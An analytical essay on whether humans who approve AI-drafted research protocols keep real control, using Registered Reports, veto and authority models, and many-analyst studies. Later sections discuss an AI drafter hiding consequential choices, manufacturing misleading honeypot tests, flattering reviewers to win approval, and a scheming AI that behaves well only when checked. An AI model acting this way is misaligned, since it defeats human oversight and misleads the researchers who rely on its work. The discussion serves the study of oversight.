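# Rubber-stamp risk when AI systems draft the research protocols that humans approve

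## What a research protocol fixes, and what approving one means

A research protocol is the written plan of a study, which the researchers fix before they collect data. It sets out the hypotheses, the measure of success, the comparison, the sample, the analysis and the rule for drawing a conclusion. Traditionally the people who ran a study also wrote its protocol. AI systems can now write one too, which can leave a person only to read and approve the draft. The worry is that this approval becomes a rubber stamp, which the person would have given whatever the protocol's important choices had been.

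A chemistry laboratory in Toronto already works in roughly this way. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent (an AI system that uses tools to plan and run multi-step studies) connected to an instrument that identifies the compounds in a sample. A chemist supplies the requirements, and the agent drafts the limits of the campaign: its objective, metric, instrument method, injection volume, budget of measurements and the wells it may sample. The chemist approves these limits once and separately switches the agent on, after which it needs no sign-off for each measurement. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

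Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a person in that chemist's position still controls the research, so the evidence has to come from related cases, such as journals that review study plans in advance and experiments on people who check machine output.

### The parts of a protocol

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) contains a form for planning machine-learning studies. It includes sample answers for a small problem, using passenger records to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic.

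| Part | Sample answer | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who will survive the disaster? | What the study is about |
| Outcome | Survived or died, from the historical record | What the model has to predict |
| Inputs | All 11 features, thinned by an automatic procedure | What the model may use |
| Sample | Hold back a random 20% of passengers for the final test; drop anyone with missing values | Whom the result describes |
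| Metric | Precision among the 100 passengers the model rates likeliest to survive, or the area under the curve | What counts as success |
| Baseline | Logistic regression, a simple standard model, on the same features | What the new model has to beat |
| Analysis | A random forest of 100 trees, with a fixed random seed | How the researcher builds the model |

The metric is the quantity the researcher uses to judge the outcome. Precision here is the share of those 100 passengers who survived, and the area under the curve is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random victim. The baseline is the method or condition the researcher compares the result against.

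The Titanic answers lack a hypothesis and a decision rule, which a fuller protocol would have. The hypothesis might be that the random forest ranks survivors better than logistic regression does. The decision rule might be to claim an improvement only if the area under the curve rises by at least 0.02 on the held-back passengers. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, wants researchers to commit to the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule in advance. For experiments on AI models, she adds the exact model version, the verbatim prompts and the rule for excluding malformed or refused answers.

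Very little of this is clerical. Dropping passengers with missing values changes the survival rate in the sample if survivors have fuller records. A baseline can be weaker than it looks because, as Hofman and colleagues point out, researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method. Hofman and colleagues' form also has a field for later changes of plan, and in the sample answer the researcher reports having dropped two features, sex and age. Women and children had priority for the lifeboats, so dropping these features makes it a different study.

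The Toronto experiment shows the same thing for the choice of metric. The chemists wanted the oxidant that produced the most of a particular dye. Some oxidants used up nearly all the starting material but gave less than a tenth of the product signal of the best condition. A protocol that scored conditions by conversion, the share of starting material used up, would have favoured the wrong oxidants, even though conversion is a reasonable metric.

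Methodologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many defensible choices in design and analysis that can each alter a result. A consequential choice is one that looks defensible and does change the study's conclusion. Vaccaro observes that many researcher degrees of freedom leave no trace in a published paper, which may present one prompt and omit the dozens tried before it. An approver reading a finished draft is in much the same position as a reader of that paper.

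### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Preregistration means recording a dated protocol before seeing the data. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), researchers who preregister language-technology studies enter their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a public website that timestamps them, then follow the plan as closely as circumstances allow.

The time stamp is evidence that the plan came before the data, but how good that evidence is depends on who recorded the time. For one of the machine-learning studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the researchers froze their plan on 26 October 2026 and computed its hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a reader check that a copy is unaltered. They acknowledge that the time of the freeze is recorded only in their own private repository, so a reader has to take the date on trust. A date also doesn't show that anyone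 else read the plan. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) complains that some writers use "preregistration" for a plan that has passed peer review and others for one that only has a time stamp.

With a Registered Report there is no such doubt. In this publication format, reviewers assess the protocol and the journal accepts it before the study runs. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, trace the modern version to proposals at two journals in 2012 and count 295 journals offering it a decade later. Peer Community In Registered Reports, a non-profit platform that researchers run, reviews such reports independently of any journal. PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers* lays out the procedure:

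1. **Submission.** The authors send in their question, hypotheses, detailed methods and analysis plan, with any pilot data. The results do not exist yet, or at least the authors do not know them.
2. **Stage 1 review.** An editor, whom the platform calls a recommender, screens the manuscript and sends it to specialists if it meets or nearly meets the criteria. The first round usually takes four to eight weeks.
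3. **Revision.** The authors change the protocol in response, sometimes over several rounds.
4. **In-principle acceptance.** The platform promises to accept the final article whatever the results, provided the authors follow the protocol and interpret the evidence fairly. It then registers the approved version.
5. **Running the study.** Authors who need to depart from the protocol must consult the recommender before data collection ends. The recommender may allow a minor change; a substantial one sends the protocol back to Stage 1.
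6. **Stage 2 review.** The reviewers check that the authors kept to the protocol and that the conclusions follow from the data. They may not reopen the hypotheses or the methods.

Reviewers at Stage 1 apply five criteria:

- **1A:** the scientific validity of the question, meaning that it is justifiable, precise enough to answer and ethical.
- **1B:** the logic, rationale and plausibility of the hypotheses, if there are any.
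- **1C:** the soundness and feasibility of the methods and analysis, including the sample size.
- **1D:** enough detail for others to replicate the study closely, and to rule out undisclosed flexibility.
- **1E:** enough outcome-neutral checks, such as positive controls, to show that the data can answer the question whichever way the answer falls.

The Society for Research in Child Development uses a similar list of six for its journal. SRCD's *Reviewer Guidelines for Registered Reports* also state that after Stage 1 the journal can accept the protocol, invite the authors to revise it, or reject it.

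That middle outcome lets Stage 1 reviewers withhold support until the authors replace a weak baseline, whereas a bare approver can only accept or reject the whole protocol. Henderson and Chambers (2022), in *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*, count it as a main benefit of the format that criticism arrives while the authors can still adjust their plans. Chambers and Tzavella note that reviewers cannot improve the design in results-blind review, a variant in which the authors have already done the study and hide the results. A person who can only click "approve" or "reject" has about as little influence over the design as a results-blind reviewer, even though the study has not yet run and would still be easy to change.

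Approval at Stage 1 is also nearly final. If a Stage 2 reviewer notices a flaw that everyone missed earlier, the usual result is a paragraph on limitations in the discussion. At the three journals where Chambers handled Registered Reports, the Stage 2 rejection rate was zero when he and Tzavella wrote. Nearly all outside influence over a design therefore comes before the data are collected.

### Four roles, three decisions

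"Human approval" covers several different jobs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A collaborator can edit the agent's plan directly, while a consultant can only describe the change and wait for the agent to produce a new plan. A later compendium, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), describes an approver as someone who needs to step in only when the agent meets a blocker it cannot resolve. The approver of a research protocol has a larger role, as the person or panel whose consent the study needs before it can start. The drafter is whoever writes the protocol, here usually an AI system.

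For protocols, four human roles cover most arrangements:

- **Approving or rejecting.** The person takes the draft whole or refuses it.
- **Amending.** The person can change parts of the draft, or insist that the drafter change them.
- **Co-writing.** The person makes choices alongside the AI system while the plan takes shape, and so sees some of the alternatives before they disappear.
- **Writing.** The person writes the protocol and the AI system only executes it.

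The distinction between rejecting a draft and amending it is not sharp. Someone who can reject a draft with comments and get a new one an hour later can, in effect, amend it. If a new draft takes a month, the same right gives them much less influence over the protocol.

The software in Toronto put the chemist in the approving role. About twenty minutes after approving the campaign, the chemist asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record and bypassed the approval workflow. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their architecture. It is mixed evidence about human control, because the chemist got the study they wanted, but the campaign ran under limits that had not gone through formal approval. The PCI Registered Reports rules on deviations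 are meant for this situation.

Choosing a research area, a specific question within it and a protocol are separate decisions, and it also matters which of them a person keeps when giving up the others. In the Toronto case, people supplied the target reaction, the agent proposed which oxidants to try at which strengths, and chemists reviewed the design. Journals also separate these decisions. SRCD asks reviewers to judge how important the question is, while PCI Registered Reports tells them not to consider its importance.

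Controlling the research question does not give someone control over the protocol. Hofman and colleagues gave six doctoral students the same question (how well can one predict depression in teenagers?) and the same survey data, which held 12 possible outcome variables. Two students chose to predict an item about general happiness, and the other four chose something else. Five of the six treated the task as sorting teenagers into classes. Someone who had approved only the question would have approved all of these studies.

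### A test of control

As a working test, an approver keeps control if preferring something different would have led to a different study, and if the approver knows which consequential choices the protocol contains. Both conditions are necessary. An AI drafter that guesses its user's preferences from past conversations might meet the first while the user doesn't know what it decided. A junior researcher who understands every choice in a draft but is in no position to refuse it meets only the second, because the study will run the same way whatever the researcher prefers.

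A rubber-stamp approval fails this test, and inattention is the familiar cause. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces commission errors, in which people accept wrong advice from the machine, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. To measure how much reviewers catch, experimenters plant a known defect, called a seeded flaw, in a document and count how many reviewers report it.

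But an attentive approval can still fail. Hofman and colleagues recount an earlier analysis of how far posts spread on social media. The researchers predicted with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least 10 re-posts. When they instead predicted how many re-posts each post would get, using the same data and model specification, the model accounted for only about 35% of the variation. Very few posts reach 10 re-posts, and if two in a hundred do, a rule that always predicts "no" is right 98% of the time.

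Suppose an AI system drafts the first version of that study, and the approver is a careful scientist who wants to know whether the spread of posts is predictable. She spends an afternoon reviewing the draft. The test data are properly separate, the sample is large, the threshold of 10 is stated exactly, and the baseline is a sensible simpler model, which would also score very high. The draft contains no errors, so she approves it. The study reports that the spread of posts is almost perfectly predictable. She would have picked the second design if she had seen the two side by side, but the draft presented the threshold as part of the question, so she never learned that it was a choice.

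Stage 1 review would not necessarily have helped her. The draft does very well on criterion 1D because it leaves nothing vague, and none of the five criteria requires authors to list the designs they rejected. A reviewer who knows the field might well object to the metric under 1C, but they would have to rely on their own knowledge, because nothing in the draft points to the problem.

The second part of the test is hard to meet in full, even for an honest drafter. Often nobody can be sure that a choice is consequential until someone has run the study both ways, and a list of every choice in a protocol would be too long to read. In practice, the approver can at best know the choices that an expert would expect to matter, so the test can miss consequential choices that the expert doesn't anticipate.

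## Formal models and arguments about approving someone else's proposal

An approver who can only say yes or no still has some influence, because a drafter who wants the study to run has to write something the approver will accept. In the 1970s, political scientists worked out how much influence this gives voters over school budgets. Economists later studied when it is worth a boss's effort to check a subordinate's proposal. Some of the assumptions in this work fit AI-written protocols badly.

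### What a veto is worth

Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) studies referenda in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, such as zero or last year's budget. The official, called the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible, knows exactly what the voters want and makes one proposal. Voters accept any budget they consider at least as good as the fallback, so the setter proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept.

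The same reasoning applies to one approver and one choice in a protocol. Suppose a chemist and an AI drafter must divide a fixed number of measurements between trying new conditions and repeating promising ones. The chemist's ideal share for new conditions is 50%, and her dislike of a plan grows in proportion to its distance from 50%. Having no study is as bad for her as a study at 20%. She will therefore accept any share from 20% to 80%, so a drafter whose ideal share is 75% can propose it and get her approval.

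Now suppose a fallback protocol at 45% will run if she rejects the draft. She accepts only drafts between 45% and 55%. If she can amend the draft, she changes it to 50%.

| What the chemist can do | Drafts she accepts | Result if the drafter wants 75 | Result if the drafter wants 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject, and have no study | 20 to 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Reject, and run a fallback at 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 | 55 |
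| Amend the draft | Any, once she has changed it | 50 | 50 |

Each one-point improvement in the fallback lowers the most the drafter can get by one point. With no fallback protocol, the plan at 75 would have passed if the chemist's ideal were anywhere from 45 to 95. Changing her preferences within that range makes no difference to the study, so she fails the first half of the test of control, even though she reads the draft carefully and understands it.

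Requiring approval for everything can leave the approver worse off. Romer and Rosenthal find that most voters may be better off when officials can raise some tax without a vote than when every tax needs one. If every tax needs a vote, the fallback is no spending at all, and voters will accept high spending to avoid that. A laboratory that runs nothing without a signature puts its approver in the same position whenever she needs a result by a deadline. Romer and Rosenthal propose testing their theory in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on its spending in 1916, raised by 6% a year. The theory predicts that districts that spent little in 1916 would later have larger budgets than similar districts that spent a lot, but they had not yet tested this.

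The assumption that the setter knows the voters' preferences matters less than it seems. A drafter who wants 90 needs to know that the chemist will accept at most 80, but a drafter who always proposes 75 will get 75 without knowing anything about the chemist or wanting anything. An AI system that always designs protocols the same way can therefore have the same effect as a strategic one, as long as its proposals fall within the range the approver accepts.

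Seeing where a draft falls among the possible options matters more to the approver than having the right to amend it. The chemist can see in the draft how the measurements are split. The scientist who approved the study of re-posts on social media did not know that the threshold of 10 was a choice, so a right to amend it would not have helped her. The 50 in the last row of the table is therefore a best case.

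The model also has a single vote and no rival proposal. Romer and Rosenthal named uncertainty and repeated votes as the next things to add, and their 1979 paper, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, went on to examine uncertain turnout and how a setter might exploit a sequence of elections. An approver who rejects an AI's draft can often get another within the hour, so she is rarely choosing between this study and none. She can also ask a different system for a competing draft, but this breaks the first drafter's monopoly only if the two drafts differ in ways that matter, and systems with similar training may make similar choices.

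### When it makes sense to check less

The chemist in this example knows what every plan is worth to her. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) instead consider a boss who must work to find out. They separate formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss who knows much less than her subordinate "optimally rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal", because she might pick something worse if she overruled him.

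In a protocol version of their model, several possible studies look alike until someone investigates them. Four quantities matter:

- **B** is the benefit to the approver of the study that is best for her.
- **α** (alpha) measures how far the two parties' interests agree. It is the share of B that the approver can expect from the drafter's favourite study. In the simplest case, it is the chance that the same study is best for both.
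- **e** is the chance that the drafter is informed, meaning that it has found out what the possible studies are worth.
- **E** is the chance that the approver is informed. She can raise E by inspecting more closely, at a rising cost.

If the approver is informed, she picks her best study and gets B. If she isn't, she accepts whatever the drafter proposes. A proposal arrives with probability e and is worth αB to her on average. Before the cost of inspection, her expected benefit is

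EB + (1 − E)αeB.

Inspecting a little more moves some probability from the second case to the first. She gains B and gives up αeB, so the marginal return to inspection is

(1 − αe)B.

She should keep inspecting until the effort of inspecting a little more equals this return. If α = 0.9, the return is 0.55B when the drafter is informed half the time and 0.145B, about a quarter as much, when the drafter is informed 95% of the time.

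Suppose the effort of reaching a given E subtracts E²B/2 from the approver's benefit. She then chooses E = 0.55 with the weaker drafter and E = 0.145 with the stronger one. She has less control with the stronger drafter, since the chance that the drafter chose the study and she rubber-stamped it rises from about 23% to 81%. But her expected benefit, net of inspection effort, also rises, from 0.60B to 0.87B. Checking less can therefore be a reasonable response to a better drafter. Experiments would be needed to tell whether real approvers check less for this reason or because they are tired.

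Easy drafting further reduces how much each draft is checked. In Aghion and Tirole's model of one boss supervising several subordinates, the burden on her depends on the total attention she gives them. With the same formula for that burden, an approver facing ten equally important drafts from the stronger drafter would cut E for each from 0.145 to 0.0145, or about one in seventy. Aghion and Tirole also find that a boss is more likely to approve without proper investigation when the decision is urgent.

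Aghion and Tirole's formula assumes that the boss and the subordinate investigate at the same time, but protocol approvers usually start reading when the draft arrives. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when they receive it. In this sequential version of the model, the subordinate makes a proposal only if he is informed, so e no longer matters once a proposal has arrived. The return to inspection is then (1 − α)B, or only 0.1B in the example.

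That result depends on subordinates keeping quiet when they know nothing. An AI system asked for a protocol will usually write one, whether or not it has a good basis for its choices. If an uninformed draft is worth nothing to the approver, the return to inspection goes back to (1 − αe)B. If running such a draft would do harm, the return is higher still.

Another difference favours stricter checking. In the original model, people put less work into proposals that a boss is likely to replace, so frequent overruling has a drawback. There is no obvious reason for an AI drafter's work to get worse because the approver rejects more of it.

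The main objection is that Aghion and Tirole take α as given, while an approver of AI-written protocols has to estimate it, mostly by inspecting drafts closely and seeing whether she would have made the same choices. Suppose she believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. With the stronger drafter, the true return to inspection is 0.525B, not the 0.145B she expects, so she checks far too little, which also leaves her with little evidence that her estimate is wrong.

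How serious this is depends on how many protocols she sees. At E = 0.145 she would properly investigate about 14 protocols in a hundred. She should disagree with the drafter's choice in one or two of them if α is 0.9 and in about seven if α is 0.5, a difference she would notice. If she saw only ten protocols, she would investigate one or two and could conclude almost nothing about α. A new version of the AI system might also have a different α, which would make her old estimate out of date. An approver who understood this would check more at the start than the formula implies, because she can also use early checks to judge how much to trust the drafter later.

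### How many chances a person gets to change the outcome

Approval usually comes once, at the end. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute, to classify arrangements by how often a person can affect the result. They model the AI system as a machine that can pause and consult the person as an oracle, an outside source whose answers the machine cannot work out itself. A question to the person counts as a "real query" if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. Halting with no output does not count as an output.

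| Class | Real queries | Route planner for a driver | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the process | Shows one route to accept or reject | Approve or reject one draft |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the final output | Shows several routes to choose from | Choose among several complete protocols |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Asks when, why and with whom the driver is travelling, and may suggest the train | Settle the metric, baseline and sample in turn, with each answer shaping the next question |

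Simply approving an AI-written protocol is therefore trivial monitoring, even if the approver supplied the research question. The same is true of the driver who enters a destination and gets only one route. Editing a finished draft is an endpoint action. Rejecting a draft with comments is involved interaction if the comments change what the drafter writes next.

Chiodo and colleagues' classification undervalues a veto because it treats the machine's procedure as settled in advance, so someone who can only stop the machine has no effect on what it produces. In the agenda-setter model, the prospect of rejection changes the draft itself. For example, a drafter who wants 90 offers 80 to avoid rejection. If the drafter knows or learns what the approver rejects, the approver has some influence that the classification misses.

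It can also overvalue questions. A drafter might ask the approver twenty questions about file formats and the wording of the title, and none about the metric. These are real queries, because every answer changes the protocol, but none concerns a consequential choice. Chiodo and colleagues warn of a more blatant version, in which the machine asks a serious question and then ignores the answer. An outsider would have to analyse the whole process to rule this out.

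The mathematics also leaves out how much a person can read. Twenty yes-or-no questions can give a driver the same choice as a single list of 2²⁰ routes, just over a million, but nobody could use the list. Similarly, an approver could settle the metric, the baseline and the rule for missing data in three short exchanges, but would struggle to compare a full written plan for every combination of them.

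People may also have less say in practice than they have on paper. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2023 case before the Court of Justice of the European Union about SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. They read the court as treating the person who nominally had a choice at the end of the process as though that person could only approve the result.

They also notice that a person is easiest to hold responsible in the arrangements that give that person the least influence. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and the legal liability fell on the employee at the wheel, although the car first warned her only 0.2 seconds before the impact. In a long exchange between a person and a machine, by contrast, it is hard to say whose choice caused the failure. An institution may like the approval step because it produces a name and a signature, whether or not the approver could have changed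 the protocol.

### Judging the draft and judging the drafter

AI safety researchers disagree about the similar question of whether AI systems could take over alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) while humans check the results. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how the work was produced. For example, one can judge a string theory textbook by reading it or by finding out who wrote it and how.

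People usually do both with human colleagues. A reviewer who reads a colleague's protocol often has good reason to think the colleague was trying to design an informative study. Carlsmith points out that such evidence about intentions is harder to get for AI systems, so more depends on examining the output. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, evidence about intentions is evidence about α that the approver can use without inspecting every draft.

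He also thinks some kinds of research are easier to check than others. The easiest is work that aims to improve a single number. Ordinary experimental science is harder but manageable, because results and further experiments expose mistakes. The hardest is conceptual work, where people can only think and argue. He is therefore fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research.

But the approver has to decide before the experiment has any results. She can calculate whether the sample is large enough, but she mostly has to think through whether the metric suits the question. Approving an experiment's protocol is therefore closer to Carlsmith's hardest case than the experiment itself is. The results may not help her afterwards either. The re-post study would have looked like a success, and repeating it would have given the same result, so only a different outcome measure could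 expose the problem.

*Automation collapse*, an essay about AI-written methods for training safe AI systems, deals with this dependence on tests. Humans could write the overall method and let AI systems fill in the details, or they could let an AI system invent the method and then judge it themselves by running experiments on the systems it produces. The essay argues that the second approach saves less human work than it appears to, because the humans need a reason to believe that their experiments would catch a bad method. Once they have spelled out that reason and the tests it relies on, they have in effect written an overall method themselves, which needs as much scrutiny as any other human-written method.

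The same argument applies to someone who trusts an AI drafter because its earlier protocols produced good results. She needs a reason to think that a bad protocol would have produced visibly bad results, and the re-post study shows that it might not.

A conscientious approver instead reads the AI system's reasoning as well as its results. The essay shows why this is hard with the example of a honeypot, a test situation built to tempt a model into misbehaving. An AI system doing the research could search through many rewordings of a harmless prompt until one produces misbehaviour, then present that prompt as a natural test. The misbehaviour would be real, but the situation might almost never arise in ordinary use. To judge the test, a reviewer would need to know in detail how the AI system found the prompt.

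One reader replied that a natural rewording of a realistic prompt is surely realistic too. The answer was that such a prompt shows the model can be tricked, but may be poor evidence that it has bad intentions. So the same test can be sound for one question and misleading for another. An approver has to notice this from the protocol alone, before any result could make her suspicious.

Another reader doubted that reading the arguments avoids the problem. If humans accept a method because an AI system's arguments persuade them, they still need some reason to think that being persuaded is evidence that the method is sound. This is a fair objection to relying on an approver's judgement in unfamiliar areas, but it is weaker where she has a record of being right about similar protocols.

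*Automation collapse* recommends looking for less automated arrangements in which humans define more of the structure. In a research protocol, the person might fix the hypothesis, metric, baseline and decision rule, and the AI system might work out the sample size and write the analysis code. This depends on the person being able to tell design from detail, and a third reader asked how the humans could be confident that the AI-supplied details were harmless. A person could easily mistake the rule about missing records in the Titanic example for a detail, so anyone who hands over the details still has to know which ones matter.

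### Whether approval can be enough

The argument that approval is enough starts from the veto, which lets the approver demand information as well as reject the worst drafts. In a variation on their model, Aghion and Tirole show that an uninformed boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that the proposal would not make a loss. The approver of a protocol could likewise refuse any draft without a small pilot comparing two metrics. This works only if she can verify what the drafter gives her.

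A veto is stronger when the two sides deal repeatedly, because a rejection that hurts the approver on one protocol can improve later ones. In the one-off example, the chemist accepts a plan at 75 because it is 25 points from her ideal, while having no study is as bad as being 30 points away. Rejecting it would leave her 5 points worse off. But if that rejection leads the drafter to propose 60 next time, she gains 15 points on the next study. Aghion and Tirole think a boss can build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, which also saves her attention for them.

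The approver can also audit afterwards. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate goes ahead without permission and the boss may later stop the project at some loss, but does so only when the stakes are high enough to justify it. Many computer experiments are easy to stop and run again, so an approver can let them start after a light check and look more closely at a random few. Those closer checks would also let her estimate α. For a clinical trial or an experiment that uses up a rare sample, an audit may come too late.

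Vetoes and audits both depend on the approver recognising a bad draft when she examines it. If she does not realise that a threshold was a choice, she will miss it in an audit too, however many protocols she samples. She will also overestimate α, because she counts every consequential choice she missed as agreement.

Repeated dealings can also backfire. A drafter that adapts to rejections learns what the approver accepts, which may differ from what she would want if she understood the alternatives. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment*, an article in *Ethics & Human Research*, raises a similar concern about research ethics committees that use language models to triage protocols. Adding human reviewers can make matters worse, it argues, because their feedback may encourage the model to flatter them or to chase signs of approval. The article offers this as an argument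 and proposes remedies, including drills that calibrate reviewers' trust. The argument does not refute the case for repeated dealings, but it makes a falling rejection rate ambiguous, because the drafts may have improved or the drafter may have become better at getting them past the approver.

All of this could happen with a drafter that has no aims of its own. If its aims differ from the approver's, it picks the draft that suits it best among those she would approve, which may be one she finds barely acceptable. It may also have a reason to make inspection difficult. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate expects a share β of his best outcome if his boss becomes informed and decides, and a share e if she stays uninformed, where e is the probability that he is informed. He gains by helping her investigate only if β is greater than e. A drafter that is informed 95% of the time would therefore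 benefit from explaining its drafts clearly only if it agreed with the approver almost completely.

Carlsmith considers the extreme case of AI systems that are "scheming", meaning that they deceive people to gain power. He thought this quite unlikely for the models available when he wrote. A scheming system could behave well whenever it expected a check, so its past conduct would no longer be good evidence about its next draft. People would have to rely almost entirely on examining the output. Carlsmith would accept this reliance only as a temporary measure, and he is more hopeful about it for experimental research than for conceptual research. Even in experimental research, an approver would be looking for flaws that the drafter had chosen because she was unlikely to notice them.

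The case for approval is reasonably good when the approver can tell good drafts from bad ones with modest effort, and poor when she cannot. More vetoes and audits will not make up for that inability, but seeing a rival draft or helping with the design might, because either could show her a choice she had missed. She stands to lose more when the defensible protocols for a question differ more in their results. For example, moving from 50% to 75% new conditions might leave the chemist's best oxidant unchanged or put a different one at the top.

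## How far design choices alone can change a study's result

Researchers have measured how much results vary across defensible protocols, either by running one experiment under many designs or by giving many teams the same data. The results often differ widely, sometimes even in the direction of the effect.

### One experiment, 2,430 versions

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. For example, people who are asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 kilometres will usually guess a greater length than people who are asked about 500 kilometres. Vaccaro tested whether language models do the same, running the experiment with every combination of six design choices.

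| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families | 9 |
| System prompt | A human-like persona, an incentive, or none | 3 |
| Distance of the anchor | High, medium or low | 3 |
| Delivery of the anchor | Comparative, embedded or incidental | 3 |
| Estimation question | Five different questions | 5 |
| Outliers | Include or exclude | 2 |

These options combine into 2,430 specifications, each a complete set of choices that a researcher could defend. For each one, Vaccaro computed an anchoring index, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore use real data to report that language models anchor much as people do, don't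 anchor at all, or shift their estimates away from the anchor.

Testing several models is no safeguard if the researcher can choose which ones to report. Vaccaro points out that someone could pick three models that happen to agree, each from a different family, and present them as a robustness check. An approver would probably find a protocol with those three models more convincing than one with a single model.

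Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether language models really anchor. Of the six choices, excluding outliers is purely a matter of method, but one model may really be more prone to anchoring than another, so part of the spread may reflect real variation in the effect. The lowest and highest of 2,430 results will also be extreme partly by chance. Still, a protocol with one model and one prompt produces a single number, which cannot show that the effect varies.

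### Human teams with the same data

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had made risky decisions in the scanner. The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, using the methods they would use in their own laboratories. All but one of the teams had published this kind of research before, and no two chose the same sequence of analysis steps.

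The teams largely agreed on four of the hypotheses. On one, 84.3% reported a significant result, and on each of the other three, only 5.7% did. On the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% reported a significant result. For every hypothesis, even the three that almost everyone rejected, at least four teams had used a method that gave a significant result, so a drafter who wanted that result could have copied a method from a working laboratory.

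Some of the disagreement came from mistakes, which a good reviewer might catch. On two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps of brain activity that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others, and four of them had specified their statistical model incorrectly. But teams whose maps closely matched also gave different answers.

Other researchers in the field found the results hard to predict. The organisers ran a betting market in which 65 researchers who had not analysed the data forecast the share of teams that would report each effect. Their lowest forecast was 47.6%, which was higher than the actual share for eight of the nine hypotheses. An approver who judges a plan before seeing results is in a similar position, although nine hypotheses are too few to show much about how well experts predict in general.

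In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams submitted analysis plans before running their models, which brings the study closer to a protocol approver's situation. The organisers promised every participant authorship whatever the result, so that no one would have a reason to seek a particular result.

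Of the 1,253 statistical models that produced estimates, about a quarter showed a significant negative effect and 17% a significant positive one. Most of the remaining estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23 and judged in 12 that the data could not test it.

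Engzell (2023) objects in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams were testing several hypotheses. They could choose between measures of immigration and among six measures of policy support (jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing). This is a good reason not to conclude that social scientists can't agree on the answer to a single precise question. It is less reassuring for an approver, because a drafter makes these same choices to turn a general question into a precise one.

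Breznau and colleagues also tried to find out which choices had affected the estimates. They catalogued features of the designs and the teams, 107 of which were common enough to analyse. The design decisions they identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, so an approver with that catalogue would still have had little idea which plan would lead to which answer.

Researchers dispute whether the teams' political views influenced their design choices. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) compared the teams by the views on immigration policy that members had stated beforehand. Teams that favoured looser immigration laws estimated more positive effects than teams that favoured tougher ones, and five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. The 2022 analysis had found no such link, but it had controlled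 for the design of each model, which would hide any influence that views had on results through design.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, then found a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. Once they corrected it, the link was no longer statistically significant. So the evidence from human researchers that design changes results is much stronger than the evidence that researchers' preferences change designs.

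### AI systems with the same data

This kind of study becomes cheap when AI systems replace human teams. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the US stock market, along with six hypotheses about how the market had changed. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human study it followed took the equivalent of 27 years of work.

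One hypothesis concerned trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because the price of a share rose over the decade. This one choice explained 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates, so an approver who knew to ask how volume was measured could have resolved the disagreement with a single question. One question would not have been enough in the immigration study.

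Design mattered much less for some of the other hypotheses. For the quoted spread, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell, the middle half of the estimates lay within 0.43 percentage points of each other. When reasonable methods agree this closely, a drafter has little power over the result.

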